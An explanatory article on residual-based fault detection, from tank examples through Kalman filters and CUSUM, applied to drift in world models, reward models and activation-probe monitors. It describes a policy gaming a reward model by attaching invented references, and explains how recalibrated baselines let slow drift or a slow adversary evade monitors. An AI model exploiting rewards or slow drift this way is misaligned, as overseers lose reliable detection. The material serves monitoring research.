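# Residual-based fault detection for drift in world models, reward models and AI monitors

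## What is a residual, and what does drift mean for a learned model?

Fault detection is a branch of control engineering that deals with noticing early when a machine or process has stopped working as it should, and finding which part caused the problem. In the model-based version, a computer runs a mathematical model alongside the real machine and subtracts the model's predictions from the sensor readings. Engineers call the difference a residual. It stays near zero while the model matches the machine, so a lasting departure from zero is a reason to look for a fault. Work on the method began in the early 1970s, and engineers have since tried it on jet engines, chemical reactors and passenger cars.

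AI systems now contain models that do a similar job. Some predict what a robot's camera will see next, and others predict how a person would rate an answer. These models come from training data instead of physics, and they can stop fitting the world without anyone noticing. Theorems from the classical theory bear on this problem, but few experiments have applied the theory to learned models, and most of those date from 2025 and 2026.

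### A tank, a pump and a sensor

The theory describes a loop around a plant, which is whatever someone wants to control or predict, such as a tank, a robot or a software agent's environment. Sensors measure the plant, and actuators such as pumps and motors act on it. A controller, which may be a one-line formula or a trained neural network, computes the next command from the sensor readings. A monitor outside the loop checks data about the plant or the controller and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

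Take a water tank whose level a pump should hold at a target. Let x(k) be the deviation from the target at time step k. The tank obeys

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + d(k),

where u(k) is the pump command, counted from the pump's usual rate, and d(k) is a pump fault, the gap between what the pump delivers and what the controller ordered. With u and d at zero, a deviation of 10 shrinks to 9 and then to 8.1, because a fuller tank drains faster. The level itself is hidden. Sensor 1 reads

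y1(k) = x(k) + s(k),

where s(k) is a sensor bias. In a healthy tank d and s are both zero. A real sensor would also add noise, and the arithmetic leaves that out so that every nonzero number has a cause.

Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, defines a fault as "an unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property" of a variable from acceptable behaviour. This definition covers the pump and the sensor, but for learned models it must also include an unwanted change in the model itself. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, distinguishes faults from failures, which are breakdowns. A faulty pump may still work tolerably. A disturbance is an unknown influence that belongs to normal operation, so it should not raise an alarm. For example, the water level drops if the neighbours draw more water every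 morning.

Detection means deciding whether something has gone wrong. Isolation means finding where the fault is, for instance in the pump or in the sensor. Chen also includes identification, which means estimating the size and nature of the fault. Chen thinks an operator can often do without identification unless the system has to be reconfigured.

The simplest monitor sounds an alarm whenever the level crosses a fixed limit. Chen says this works badly because a change in operating conditions can push a healthy signal over the limit, and because a single fault can push many signals over their limits at once and so look like several faults. Aircraft builders have long handled this better by installing several sensors for the same quantity and taking a majority vote among the readings. Having two or more ways to obtain one quantity is called redundancy. Extra sensors cost money, add weight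 and take up space. A model provides redundancy without them, because it gives a second estimate of the level from data already available.

For the tank, the simplest residual compares each new reading with a prediction from the previous one:

r(k+1) = y1(k+1) − [0.9y1(k) + u(k)].

Suppose the sensor reads 10 and the controller sets u to −2, so that the pump runs slower than usual. The model predicts 9 − 2 = 7. If the next reading is 7, the residual is zero; if it is 7.5, the residual is 0.5. Putting the two tank equations into the definition gives

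r(k+1) = d(k) + s(k+1) − 0.9s(k).

The level and the command cancel out, so the residual of a healthy tank stays at zero whatever their values. No fixed limit on the level could achieve this. Observers and parity relations, the standard ways of building residuals, are more elaborate versions of this subtraction.

Faults also differ in how they develop over time. Isermann distinguishes abrupt faults, intermittent ones that come and go, and incipient ones, which he describes as drift-like. Drift is an incipient fault, in which a model that once fitted gradually stops fitting. If the sensor bias grows by 0.01 per step, the reading is wrong by 1 after 100 steps, but the residual has risen gradually to only 0.109. If the same bias of 1 appeared all at once, the residual would jump to 1 for one step and then settle at 0.1.

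A slightly inaccurate model can also produce a residual of about 0.1 on a healthy tank. If an engineer had fitted the coefficient as 0.89 instead of 0.9, the residual at a deviation of 10 would be 0.1 with nothing broken. Chen writes that a perfectly accurate model of a physical system is never available, so the mismatch between model and process can mask incipient faults. He calls detecting such faults perhaps the hardest challenge for algorithms in safety-critical settings.

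Chen traces the idea of replacing spare hardware with a model to Beard's 1971 MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*. Beard designed a detection filter, which computes the sensor output expected if nothing had failed and subtracts it from the actual output. He designed it so that different failures push this difference in recognisably different directions. In the same year Mehra and Peschon proposed statistical tests on the residuals of a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates a plant's hidden state from noisy readings. The tests checked whether the residuals kept their normal mean and spread and showed no pattern over time. Jones developed Beard's filter further in another MIT thesis, *Failure detection in linear systems* (1973). In 1995 Chen listed neural networks among the subjects for future research, as a tool for diagnosing faults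 in nonlinear plants. Researchers began applying the theory to world models, reward models and AI monitors much more recently, and have so far done so only in part.

### How a learned model drifts

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observation, or an internal code for it, from past observations and actions. The bracketed term in the tank's residual is a very small world model. Today's world models are large neural networks, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes several ways of using them. In one, a planner runs the model forward under many candidate action sequences and picks the sequence with the best predicted result. An error in the model can then make an unsafe action look acceptable. The search also tends to select actions affected by such errors, because it favours actions whose predicted outcomes are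 too optimistic.

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies planners whose world model is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change after training. If a robot arm's joint slips or an axis loses its calibration, the arm executes every command in a distorted form, but the model still predicts the motion of the arm as it was before the fault. The distortion may also grow slowly. On a real arm, the researchers introduced an offset at the base joint that no joint encoder (the sensor for a joint's angle) registered, and the arm missed its targets by about 36 millimetres. When a model is frozen, drift is a change in how well it fits the physical system, so inspecting the network alone would not reveal it.

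A reward model scores outputs or outcomes in place of the judgement it was trained to imitate, usually that of human raters. Developers use the scores to train a second model, the policy, and this training causes drift. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how the policy gradually produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the scores become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. For example, raters might prefer answers with references because references usually come with careful work. A reward model trained on their choices would give credit for references, and the policy could eventually learn to attach references, some of them invented, to every answer. The scores would stay high while the answers got worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that good predictions on the original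 distribution of responses do not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy produces.

People's preferences can also change, and a reward model trained on their earlier choices then no longer matches them, even if the policy stays the same. If we treat the reward model as a sensor for what people want, this kind of drift resembles the growing bias s in the tank. The analogy is imperfect because the tank has a true level, whereas it is often unclear what the true value of an answer would be, or who could measure it.

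Where a true value exists, a reward model need not drift, at least over a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which every question had an answer key, so the researchers could subtract the true value from the reward throughout training. The difference stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps, so the reward was consistently slightly too low. This difference is a residual, with the answer key serving as a second sensor.

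Finally, monitors are often learned as well. A common type in AI safety is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and flags, say, a harmful request. Its plant is another network, which developers keep changing. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a case of gradual drift. Researchers fitted a probe to a base model and froze the probe while the model went through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The probe's score fell at each successive checkpoint measured, from 0.864 to 0.714 overall. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so much of the drop came from keeping the old probe.

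Drift can also be abrupt, as when a software update changes a model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two open-weight language models and retested them after routine changes to the models. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54 per cent of the test cases lost at least 0.05 AUC, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision, fewer than 4 per cent lost that much.

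### When the model is a suspect

Beard explicitly assumed that all failures and changes occur in the plant and that the data processing is reliable. Most of the classical theory relies on some version of these assumptions. Engineers trust the model and inspect the plant when the residual becomes nonzero. With a learned model, they can no longer presume that the plant is at fault, because the model may be wrong and a nonzero residual does not show which of the two failed.

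The reason is visible in the simplest residual that Isermann gives, in which a fixed model runs parallel to the process. Before any fault enters, the output error is

r′ = (G_p − G_M)u,

where G_p stands for the response of the process to its input u, and G_M for the response of the model. Only the difference between the two appears. Isermann then sets them equal, which is the assumption of a trusted model, and what remains in the residual is the effect of faults. Without that step, the formula gives no reason to blame the process before the model.

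In the tank example, the model predicted 7 and the sensor read 7.5. The pump may have delivered −1.5 when the controller ordered −2. The sensor may have just acquired a bias of 0.5. Or the tank may have begun to drain more slowly, with a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.9, since 0.95 × 10 − 2 is also 7.5. The coefficient could equally have been 0.95 all along, and the model fitted badly. A changed tank and a badly fitted model produce the same numbers from this step onward, so only earlier residuals could distinguish them. If the model was learned, its training data may also have contained no examples at this tank level, in which case it was accurate wherever anyone had checked but had no basis for a prediction here.

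Classical engineers in Chen's tradition also knew that their models were imperfect, and much of his thesis is about building residuals that respond to faults and ignore modelling errors. But their designs generally require some knowledge of how the modelling errors enter the equations, and we usually lack that knowledge for a network with millions of weights.

One answer is to check whether the model is within its range before interpreting the residual. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physical equations with an ensemble of neural networks, each trained separately on data from normal operation. If the networks disagree strongly, the method reports "out of range", whatever the size of the residual. If they agree and the residual is large, it reports a fault. If they agree and the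 residual is small, it reports "no conclusion" and never declares the system healthy. The scheme is sensible, but it depends on the networks disagreeing whenever they are out of range, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

Li and colleagues prove, for small shifts and under stated assumptions about the model's errors, that the overall size of a residual combines the effect of a fault with the model's own error, and that the two can partly cancel. For example, a weakened actuator moves the robot less, which can reduce the model's own error. The residual may then shrink even though the robot is faulty.

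*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an agent's episodes can be insufficient to explain why it earned less reward than it could have. If the agent plans with a learned world model, some of the shortfall may come from its limited planning and some from errors in the model. For a fixed planner and a fixed world model, the theorem gives a family of environments in which the same shortfall divides between the two causes in any proportion, while the agent's episodes have identical statistics. No number of these episodes can therefore determine the split. The world model may even be exact on everything the agent has visited, with the ambiguity entirely in actions it never tried. Determining the split requires information from outside the record, for instance from trying those actions.

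Some classical fault detection methods have been carried over to learned models with little change. Li and colleagues describe their setting as classical statistical fault detection "with the physical model replaced by a learned one". *AgentSoV* (2026) fits a model of how variation spreads through a team of language model agents, then attributes a failure to the stage whose disturbance would best explain the observed residuals. Other work borrows from the classical methods more loosely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* advises developers to track score distributions, disagreement among verifiers, and examples with a high reward but weak independent support. These checks resemble the limit checks and redundancy used in control engineering, but without the conditions under which either is known to work.

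## How is a residual computed from a model and a stream of data?

The residual in the tank example, y1(k+1) − [0.9y1(k) + u(k)], uses only the two latest sensor readings. After the first step, a sensor bias of 1 leaves the residual at only 0.1, which noise can easily hide. Engineers therefore usually include more past data, through either a running estimate of the hidden level or a longer window of readings. The standard constructions are the observer, the parity relation and the Kalman filter's innovation. Their properties can be derived algebraically for linear plants, while the evidence for the learned versions comes from experiments.

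### The observer

An observer is a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant and receives the same commands. At each step it also shifts its estimate of the level, written x̂(k), by a fixed fraction of the current residual. Engineers call this fraction the gain. With a gain of 0.4, the tank's observer is

x̂(k+1) = 0.9x̂(k) + u(k) + 0.4r(k), where r(k) = y1(k) − x̂(k).

Subtracting this from the tank's own equation removes the command u, which appears in both. The estimation error e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k) then obeys

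e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + d(k) − 0.4s(k),

and the residual is r(k) = e(k) + s(k). In a healthy tank a wrong starting estimate halves at every step, and the residual goes to zero with it.

If the pump begins to deliver 0.5 more than the controller orders, the error rises through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1.0. At 1.0, the halving removes as much per step as the fault adds, so the residual settles there, at twice the size of the fault.

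With a sensor bias of 1, the residual jumps to 1, falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and finally settles at 0.2. The sensor is still off by 1, but the residual now shows only a fifth of that error. The reading y1 is the only measurement of the level, so the correction moves the estimate towards it even when it is wrong. The estimate settles at 0.8 too high, where the model's dynamics reduce the excess by a tenth per step, which is 0.08, and the correction adds back 0.4 × 0.2, which is also 0.08.

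With gain L, each step multiplies the error by 0.9 − L. The table compares three values of L. Its noise column gives the standard deviation of the noise in the estimate when the sensor noise has standard deviation 1.

| Gain | Starting error left after three steps | Noise in the estimate | Final residual, pump fault of 0.5 | Final residual, sensor bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
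| 0.4 | 12.5% | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A high gain corrects a bad estimate quickly but lets more sensor noise into it. It also weakens the residual's lasting response to both faults. Wahlberg and Bittencourt, in *Observers Data Only Fault Detection*, also found that raising the gain made the residual less sensitive in a simulated electric motor. A gain of zero turns the observer into a plain simulation of the tank. That gives the largest residuals, but an error in the starting estimate fades only as fast as the tank itself settles, and in an unstable plant it would grow. At a gain of 0.9, the estimate depends only on the latest reading, which gives the two-reading residual again.

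### The parity relation

A parity relation requires no running estimate. It is an equation that the readings and commands in a short window must satisfy if nothing has failed. *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1985) constructs one by taking the readings from several successive steps and subtracting the effect of the commands, which the model supplies. In a healthy, noise-free plant, the remainder depends only on the unknown state at the start of the window. The method then weights the readings so that this state cancels out.

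For two readings of the tank, the remainder is the pair x(k−1) and 0.9x(k−1). Weights of −0.9 and 1 make the sum zero for every possible level, so a healthy tank satisfies

y1(k) − 0.9y1(k−1) − u(k−1) = 0.

The left side is the two-reading residual again. A third reading allows a second relation,

y1(k) − 0.81y1(k−2) − 0.9u(k−2) − u(k−1) = 0.

A lasting pump fault of 0.5 moves this residual to 0.95 instead of 0.5, and a lasting bias of 1 moves it to 0.19 instead of 0.1. In general, a window of L steps from a plant with n_y sensors and n_x hidden states gives Ln_y − n_x independent relations. Lou and colleagues also give a geometric description, in which healthy readings lie in a subspace and the weights of a parity relation are perpendicular to it. The residual therefore measures how far the data have left the subspace.

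The observer and the parity relation are closer than they look. If p(k) is the two-reading parity residual, a little algebra shows that the observer with gain 0.4 computes

r(k+1) = 0.5r(k) + p(k+1).

The observer's residual is the parity residual plus a weighted sum of earlier parity residuals, with less weight on older ones. For a bias of 1, the parity residual p is 1, 0.1, 0.1 and so on, and the formula gives the 1, 0.6, 0.4 found above. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) uses the general form of this relation, which connects the residuals of any two observer gains. The choice of gain therefore determines how much weight older evidence receives, but adds no information about the plant.

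### The Kalman filter's innovation

So far the gain has been a free choice, but a Kalman filter computes it from the noise variances. For the tank, let Q be the variance of small random pushes on the level and R the variance of the sensor noise. The filter tracks the variance P of its error in predicting the level, and sets the gain to 0.9P/(P + R). With R = 1 and Q = 0.44, P settles at 0.8 and the gain at 0.4, so the observer above is the Kalman filter for these variances. With smaller random pushes, the gain would be lower because the model's prediction would be more accurate relative to the sensor.

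Engineers call the filter's residual the innovation because it is the part of a new reading that earlier data could not predict. If the model and the variances are right and the noise is Gaussian, successive innovations are independent, with mean zero and variance P + R, here 1.8. An alarm threshold can be set almost directly from this healthy behaviour.

However, the Kalman gain is chosen to minimise the error in the estimated level, not to make faults visible. In the tank, a lasting bias of 1 shifts the innovation by 0.2, or about 0.15 of its standard deviation. With zero gain and the same noise, the residual's standard deviation rises to 1.82, but the bias shifts the residual by the full 1, or 0.55 of a standard deviation.

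Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection*, derive the general version from an earlier theorem. The zero-gain residual has the better ratio of fault to noise when the fault varies more slowly than the disturbances, as steps and drifts typically do. They ran 5,000 simulations of a small linear plant with a perfect model and set the detectors to a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. After a step fault, the latest innovation alone flagged 1.4 per cent of the faulty samples, hardly more than its false alarm rate, while the zero-gain residual flagged 79.6 per cent. For a drift, the figures were 1.5 and 61.5 per cent. The innovation spiked when the step occurred and then fell sharply, much as the tank's residual does after a bias.

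The innovations still contained evidence of the fault, but only a little in each. When Zhou and Zhu summed the squared innovations over 2,000 samples, detection of the step rose to 75.0 per cent. The zero-gain residual can also miss faults. It flagged a sinusoidal fault no more often than it raised false alarms, while the long sum of innovations caught 85.2 per cent of the faulty samples. In drift detection too, the latest prediction error can look normal long after the fault has begun.

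### What a residual has to ignore

In *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, Varga (2018) writes every linear residual as a sum of contributions from four sources: known commands, disturbances, faults and noise. Given a correct model, the designer can always make the commands' contribution zero. The disturbances should cancel too, but this requires enough measurements, and Varga treats any disturbances that can't be cancelled as noise. Every fault must leave a nonzero contribution. Noise never cancels completely, so the designer can only reduce it. Varga warns that a filter that reduces the noise may also reduce the contribution of the faults. Dividing a residual by a thousand, for example, shrinks both equally, so faults are no easier to detect.

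The tank meets the requirement for commands at every gain, because u dropped out of the error equation, but it fails the requirement for disturbances. When the neighbours draw more water in the morning, the loss enters the tank's equation at the same place as the pump fault d, so any filter that cancels the draw also cancels the fault. A flow meter on the outlet would solve this by making the draw a known input. For larger plants, conditions on the ranks of certain matrices determine which disturbances a filter can cancel without also cancelling a fault.

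Some residuals are designed to estimate the size of a fault as well as detect it. In *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation*, Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025) derive exact conditions under which a linear filter attached to a nonlinear plant cancels the disturbances and outputs the size of the fault. They tested the design on a simulated chemical reactor with faults in its cooling system and its sensor. The conditions are stricter than those for detection alone, and the designer must know the form of the fault beforehand, such as a step or a ramp.

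### When the model is slightly wrong

These cancellations depend on the model's accuracy. Fitting the tank's coefficient as 0.89 instead of 0.9 left 0.1 in the two-reading residual at a deviation of 10. If an operator holds the level there, the same 0.1 enters the observer's error equation at every step, in the same place as the pump fault. With a gain of 0.4, the residual settles at 0.196 although nothing is broken, close to the 0.2 that a sensor bias of 1 produced. Lowering the gain to zero raises the false residual to 0.91, so the setting that was best at exposing faults also gives the largest residual from model error. Wahlberg and Bittencourt describe the choice of gain as a compromise between fault sensitivity and model uncertainty.

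Unlike noise, model error does not average out. Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, study this on a simulated farm of seven floating wind turbines. Their turbine model contains aerodynamic coefficients whose exact values are unknown. The model uses the same wrong coefficients at every time step, so residuals may be correlated over time even when the turbine is healthy. They put a probability distribution on the coefficients and carry it through the whole observer design. This gives a range of residuals that a healthy turbine could produce, which they use when setting the alarm threshold.

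Lou and colleagues deal with the problem earlier, when choosing which residuals to compute. Their idea came from aircraft work in which engineers assessed each source of information separately and used only the most reliable. An observer built on the complete model mixes reliable relations with unreliable ones. Lou and colleagues instead ask the engineer to list several plausible versions of the model. Each version has its own subspace of healthy readings, and usually no set of weights is at right angles to all of them.

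They therefore scale the versions so that likely movements of the plant count more, stack the results in one matrix, and compute its singular value decomposition. This standard factorisation sorts directions by how much of the matrix lies along each. The directions with the smallest singular values give the weights whose residuals stay closest to zero on average across the versions. This single calculation produces a complete list of parity relations, ordered from least to most affected by model error.

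A variant of the tank shows what this costs. Suppose the coefficient is either 0.85 or 0.95, and the pump runs at its usual rate, so u = 0. The two-reading relation with a compromise coefficient of 0.9 is wrong by 0.5 at a deviation of 10. With three readings, the expression

y1(k) − 1.8y1(k−1) + 0.8075y1(k−2)

is exactly zero in both versions, because 1.8 is the sum of the two candidates and 0.8075 is their product. The decomposition would put it first. But a lasting sensor bias of 1 moves it by only 0.0075, against 0.1 for the two-reading relation, and a lasting pump fault of 0.5 moves it by at most 0.075, against 0.5. An abrupt bias would still cause a jump at first, whereas a slow one would hardly register.

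Lou and colleagues give a second criterion for this conflict, which favours weights that keep the residual small in the healthy versions of the model and large in the failed ones. This criterion requires a model of the failure. An engineer can usually write one for a leaking pipe, but it is less clear what such a model would be for a neural network that has failed in a way nobody anticipated.

Model error also matters on real hardware. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022) reports tests on a laboratory rig with three connected tanks, one of which had a 5 per cent leak. A detector that projects the data onto the set of healthy behaviours found the leak, but two observer-based detectors, one of them a Kalman filter, missed it. The paper concludes that the Kalman filter performs less well when the model is uncertain. The tests covered only one rig and one kind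 of plant, but the result agrees with the arithmetic above.

### Residual generators that come from training

When the equations are unknown, a neural network can learn normal behaviour from data, and its prediction error can serve as the residual. Some researchers keep the structure of an observer and train only part of it. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues) feeds the sensor readings into a fixed linear system and uses a trained neural network to convert that system's internal state into an estimate of the plant's state. The plant was a simulated network of ten coupled oscillators with sensors on five of them, and the training data contained no faults.

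When a sensor failed abruptly, its residual jumped and the method identified it at once. When a bias came in along a smooth curve, the learned observer followed the faulty sensor and the residual shrank again, like the falling sequence in the tank example. The researchers could detect the fault but not tell which sensor was responsible, because their isolation test looks for a sudden change in the residual. The method still detected and located two other gradual faults, a slowly growing oscillation and slowly growing noise, with a small delay.

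*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) adds two neural networks to a conventional observer, one to estimate actuator faults and the other to estimate sensor faults. Their hidden layers are trained offline, and only the last layers adapt during operation.

Other designs do not use an observer. In *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the winning entry in a 2025 competition on diagnosing faults in a car engine, with data from a real test bed. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on two fault-free driving runs. The network compressed the last five samples of the engine's signals into four numbers and reconstructed the current sample from them. The residual was the difference between the real sample and the reconstructed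 one. To suppress isolated false alarms, the system declared a fault only when the network had flagged 80 per cent of the previous seven seconds.

The competition supplied 23 runs with faults, in which a sensor reading was off by 5 to 20 per cent or air leaked from the intake manifold. The system flagged 87 per cent of the faulty time in these runs and raised no false alarms. The researchers had used 16 of the runs for tuning, but the system did about as well on the other seven, flagging 90 per cent of the faulty time on average. The smaller leak was the hardest fault to detect, and the system flagged it only in the last 14 per cent of the run.

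The organisers then scored the entry on a new driving cycle that represented city traffic. It detected every fault, but its false alarm rate averaged 52.6 per cent and was 91.3 per cent on a run with no fault, where only the driving had changed. In Varga's terms, the contribution of the known commands to the residual was no longer zero. A classical design cancels the commands by algebra, for every command the driver could give, whereas a trained network learns to cancel them only for the kinds of driving in its data. The entry's results on the first 23 runs did not reveal this limitation.

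The out-of-range check of Mohammadi and colleagues addresses this weakness by discarding samples on which an ensemble of networks disagrees. They tested it on a simulated system of two water tanks, together with a threshold that widens where the data are noisy. With both in place, the rate at which residuals responded to faults they should have ignored fell from 14.1 to 2.2 per cent, but the rate at which they missed faults they should have responded to rose from 21.1 to 43.8 per cent. Most of that increase came from the out-of-range check, because a fault can push the data outside the training range, and the check then discards the samples that contain the fault.

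Even after both measures, one residual still reacted to a blockage below the second tank, although the physical structure of the system implied that it should not. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the network learning a correlation between signals instead of their physical relation. The correlation held as long as the tanks had no faults, so a test on normal data could not have revealed the mistake.

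## How does an alarm rule separate slow drift from noise?

A residual fluctuates even when nothing is wrong, so an engineer needs a rule for when it has moved far enough to justify an alarm. In *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, Chow (1980) designs this rule in a second stage, after constructing the residual. Chow notes that a system that responds quickly to abrupt changes must also be sensitive to noise, so faster detection is less accurate. He models failures as abrupt changes, as most of the theory does. Slow drift is harder to detect because it stays much smaller than the noise for a long time.

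To compare the rules, we measure the residual in units of its own standard deviation, so a healthy residual has mean 0 and variance 1. We also assume that successive values are independent, as a Kalman filter's innovations are when its model is right. A fault shifts the mean to δ, and the operator accepts an average of one false alarm per 10,000 steps.

### From single readings to running sums

The simplest rule, which quality engineers call a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a fixed threshold. If only upward shifts matter, one false alarm per 10,000 steps requires a threshold of 3.72. After a shift of 1, a residual exceeds that threshold about once in 305 steps. After a shift of 0.1, it does so about once in 6,800 steps, not much more often than with no shift. In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note that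 this chart is the best rule for catching a change at the step when it occurs. Its weakness is that it ignores all earlier residuals.

A chi-square test adds up the squares of the last N residuals. For a healthy plant the sum follows the chi-square distribution, with mean N and variance 2N, which gives the threshold. Squaring makes the test respond to shifts in either direction and to an increase in the noise. Zhou and Zhu's sum of 2,000 squared innovations was a test of this kind. But squaring also makes small shifts smaller. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01 per step to the sum, so the window must contain 20,000 residuals before the sum rises by one of its own standard deviations. A plain sum of the residuals rises by one of its standard deviations after 100.

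The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps the sign of each residual. It gives each residual a score, the logarithm of how much more probable that value is after the fault than before it. For a shift of δ in unit-variance Gaussian noise, the score is δ[r(k) − δ/2]. The rule adds the scores and never lets the total fall below zero:

W(k) = max(0, W(k−1) + δ[r(k) − δ/2]).

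The rule raises an alarm when W, the running total of the scores with a floor at zero, reaches a threshold b. With δ = 1, for example, the residuals 0.2, −0.4, 1.3 and 1.1 score −0.3, −0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so W goes through 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.4. In a healthy plant the average score is −δ²/2, so W keeps returning to zero. After the shift the average is +δ²/2, so W climbs. Without the floor, a long healthy period would push the total far below zero, and it would have to climb back before a later fault could raise an alarm.

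CUSUM requires a value of δ in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) method instead searches all possible starting times and shift sizes for the combination that best explains the data. If the last n residuals sum to S, the best-fitting shift is S/n and its total score is S²/(2n). The GLR statistic is the largest such score over all n. Xie and colleagues point out that, except in special cases, this statistic can't be updated from its previous value as W can, so engineers usually search only a recent window. This saves computation, but misses any fault that takes more data to detect than the window holds.

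### How long the evidence takes to build up

After the shift, each residual adds δ²/2 to the CUSUM on average. For other distributions, the corresponding quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how much information one sample carries about the change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the two relations that matter here. The time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^b, and the expected delay is about b/D. If T is the acceptable mean time between false alarms, setting b = ln T gives the delay law:

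expected delay ≈ ln T / D.

The law is a theorem about the limit in which false alarms become very rare. In that limit, CUSUM achieves the delay the law gives, and no rule can achieve a shorter one. For T = 10,000, the logarithm is 9.21, and the table shows the resulting delays in steps.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Information per step | Delay by the law | CUSUM, corrected for T = 10,000 | Fixed threshold on single readings |
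|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 305 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 | 1,560 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 600 | 6,800 |

The correction matters most for the faintest shift. The e^b relation leaves out a constant factor, which is about 200 for a shift of 0.1, so a threshold of 9.21 would produce only one false alarm in two million steps. If we approximate W by a continuous random walk, a threshold of 4.0 gives one false alarm in 10,000 steps and reduces the delay to about 600 steps. The law is still a good guide to the main trade-off. Halving the shift quadruples the predicted delay, while reducing the false alarm rate tenfold lengthens it by only a quarter.

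In the tank, a lasting sensor bias of 1 shifted the Kalman filter's innovation by 0.15 standard deviations. According to the law, a shift of this size takes about 830 steps to detect.

Gradual changes are also slow to detect in practice. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) reports tests of a drift detector attached to a predictor of extreme interference levels. The detector found an abrupt step within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to find a gradual ramp. When only the load changed, it missed the shift altogether in about a quarter of the runs.

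Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the delay law to learned monitors that read a language model's answer token by token and try to flag the start of a hallucination. Human annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Itkin estimated that the monitors' input features carried 3.5 nats (natural-log units) of information per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the law gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector, a recurrent network whose output went into a CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens on average, counting only the 24 per cent of hallucinations it caught.

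Most of the gap came from the network's score, which retained only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats. With 0.78 nats, the law predicts 5.9 tokens, and the remaining factor of two arises because successive scores were far from independent. Rescaling the scores could not help, since it changes the threshold by the same proportion. A Hotelling statistic, a multivariate relative of the chi-square sum, took 18.1 tokens. The law helps distinguish a shortage of information from a poor alarm rule. Li and colleagues have tested a related detection law on a frozen world model. A second monitor adds less information than the law suggests if its errors are correlated with those of the first.

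### How recalibration hides slow drift

All these rules assume that someone knows the mean of a healthy residual. In practice that baseline comes from data, and operators often keep updating it so that seasonal changes or normal wear don't set off alarms. Suppose the baseline moves 1 per cent of the way to each new residual, while a fault makes the residual drift upwards by 0.001 per step. Leaving out the noise, the gap g between the residual and the baseline follows

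g(k+1) = 0.99g(k) + 0.001.

The gap settles at 0.1, where the baseline rises as much per step as the drift does. After 5,000 steps, the total drift is 5, but the baseline has risen to 4.9, so the monitor still shows a gap of only 0.1. In general, the visible gap equals the drift per step divided by the fraction of the gap that the baseline closes each step.

CUSUM does not solve this problem. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.5 subtracts 0.25 from every gap before adding it, so a gap of 0.1 pushes W down on average. One tuned to a shift of 0.1 subtracts only 0.05 and would eventually raise an alarm, but a drift one quarter as fast would leave a gap of 0.025, which that rule would also miss. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves a related result for a baseline computed from a rolling window of independent observations. Once the window contains only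 data from after a lasting shift, the probability of an alarm returns to the false alarm rate. The paper argues that a rolling baseline absorbs shifts in the same way when used with a CUSUM.

The remedy is to freeze the reference by computing the baseline once, from a period known to be healthy. The full drift then stays in the residual. The information from each step grows with the square of the drift, and the total reaches 9.21 nats after about 380 steps, when the drift is only 0.38. A rule designed around the known shape of the drift could raise an alarm at about that point.

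An alarm rule that catches slow drift also raises false alarms when normal conditions change. Chongder (2026), in *Q-TRACE*, had this problem when monitoring simulated eavesdropping on quantum communication links, run on an IBM quantum processor. The first reference data came from different operating conditions, and every monitor tested raised alarms on links that nobody was attacking. With reference data from matching conditions, Chongder's monitor detected the eavesdropper in all 14 attacked cases and raised no false alarms in the 66 cases without an attack. Coursey and colleagues' car engine detector had a similar problem in city traffic. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch every slow adversary.

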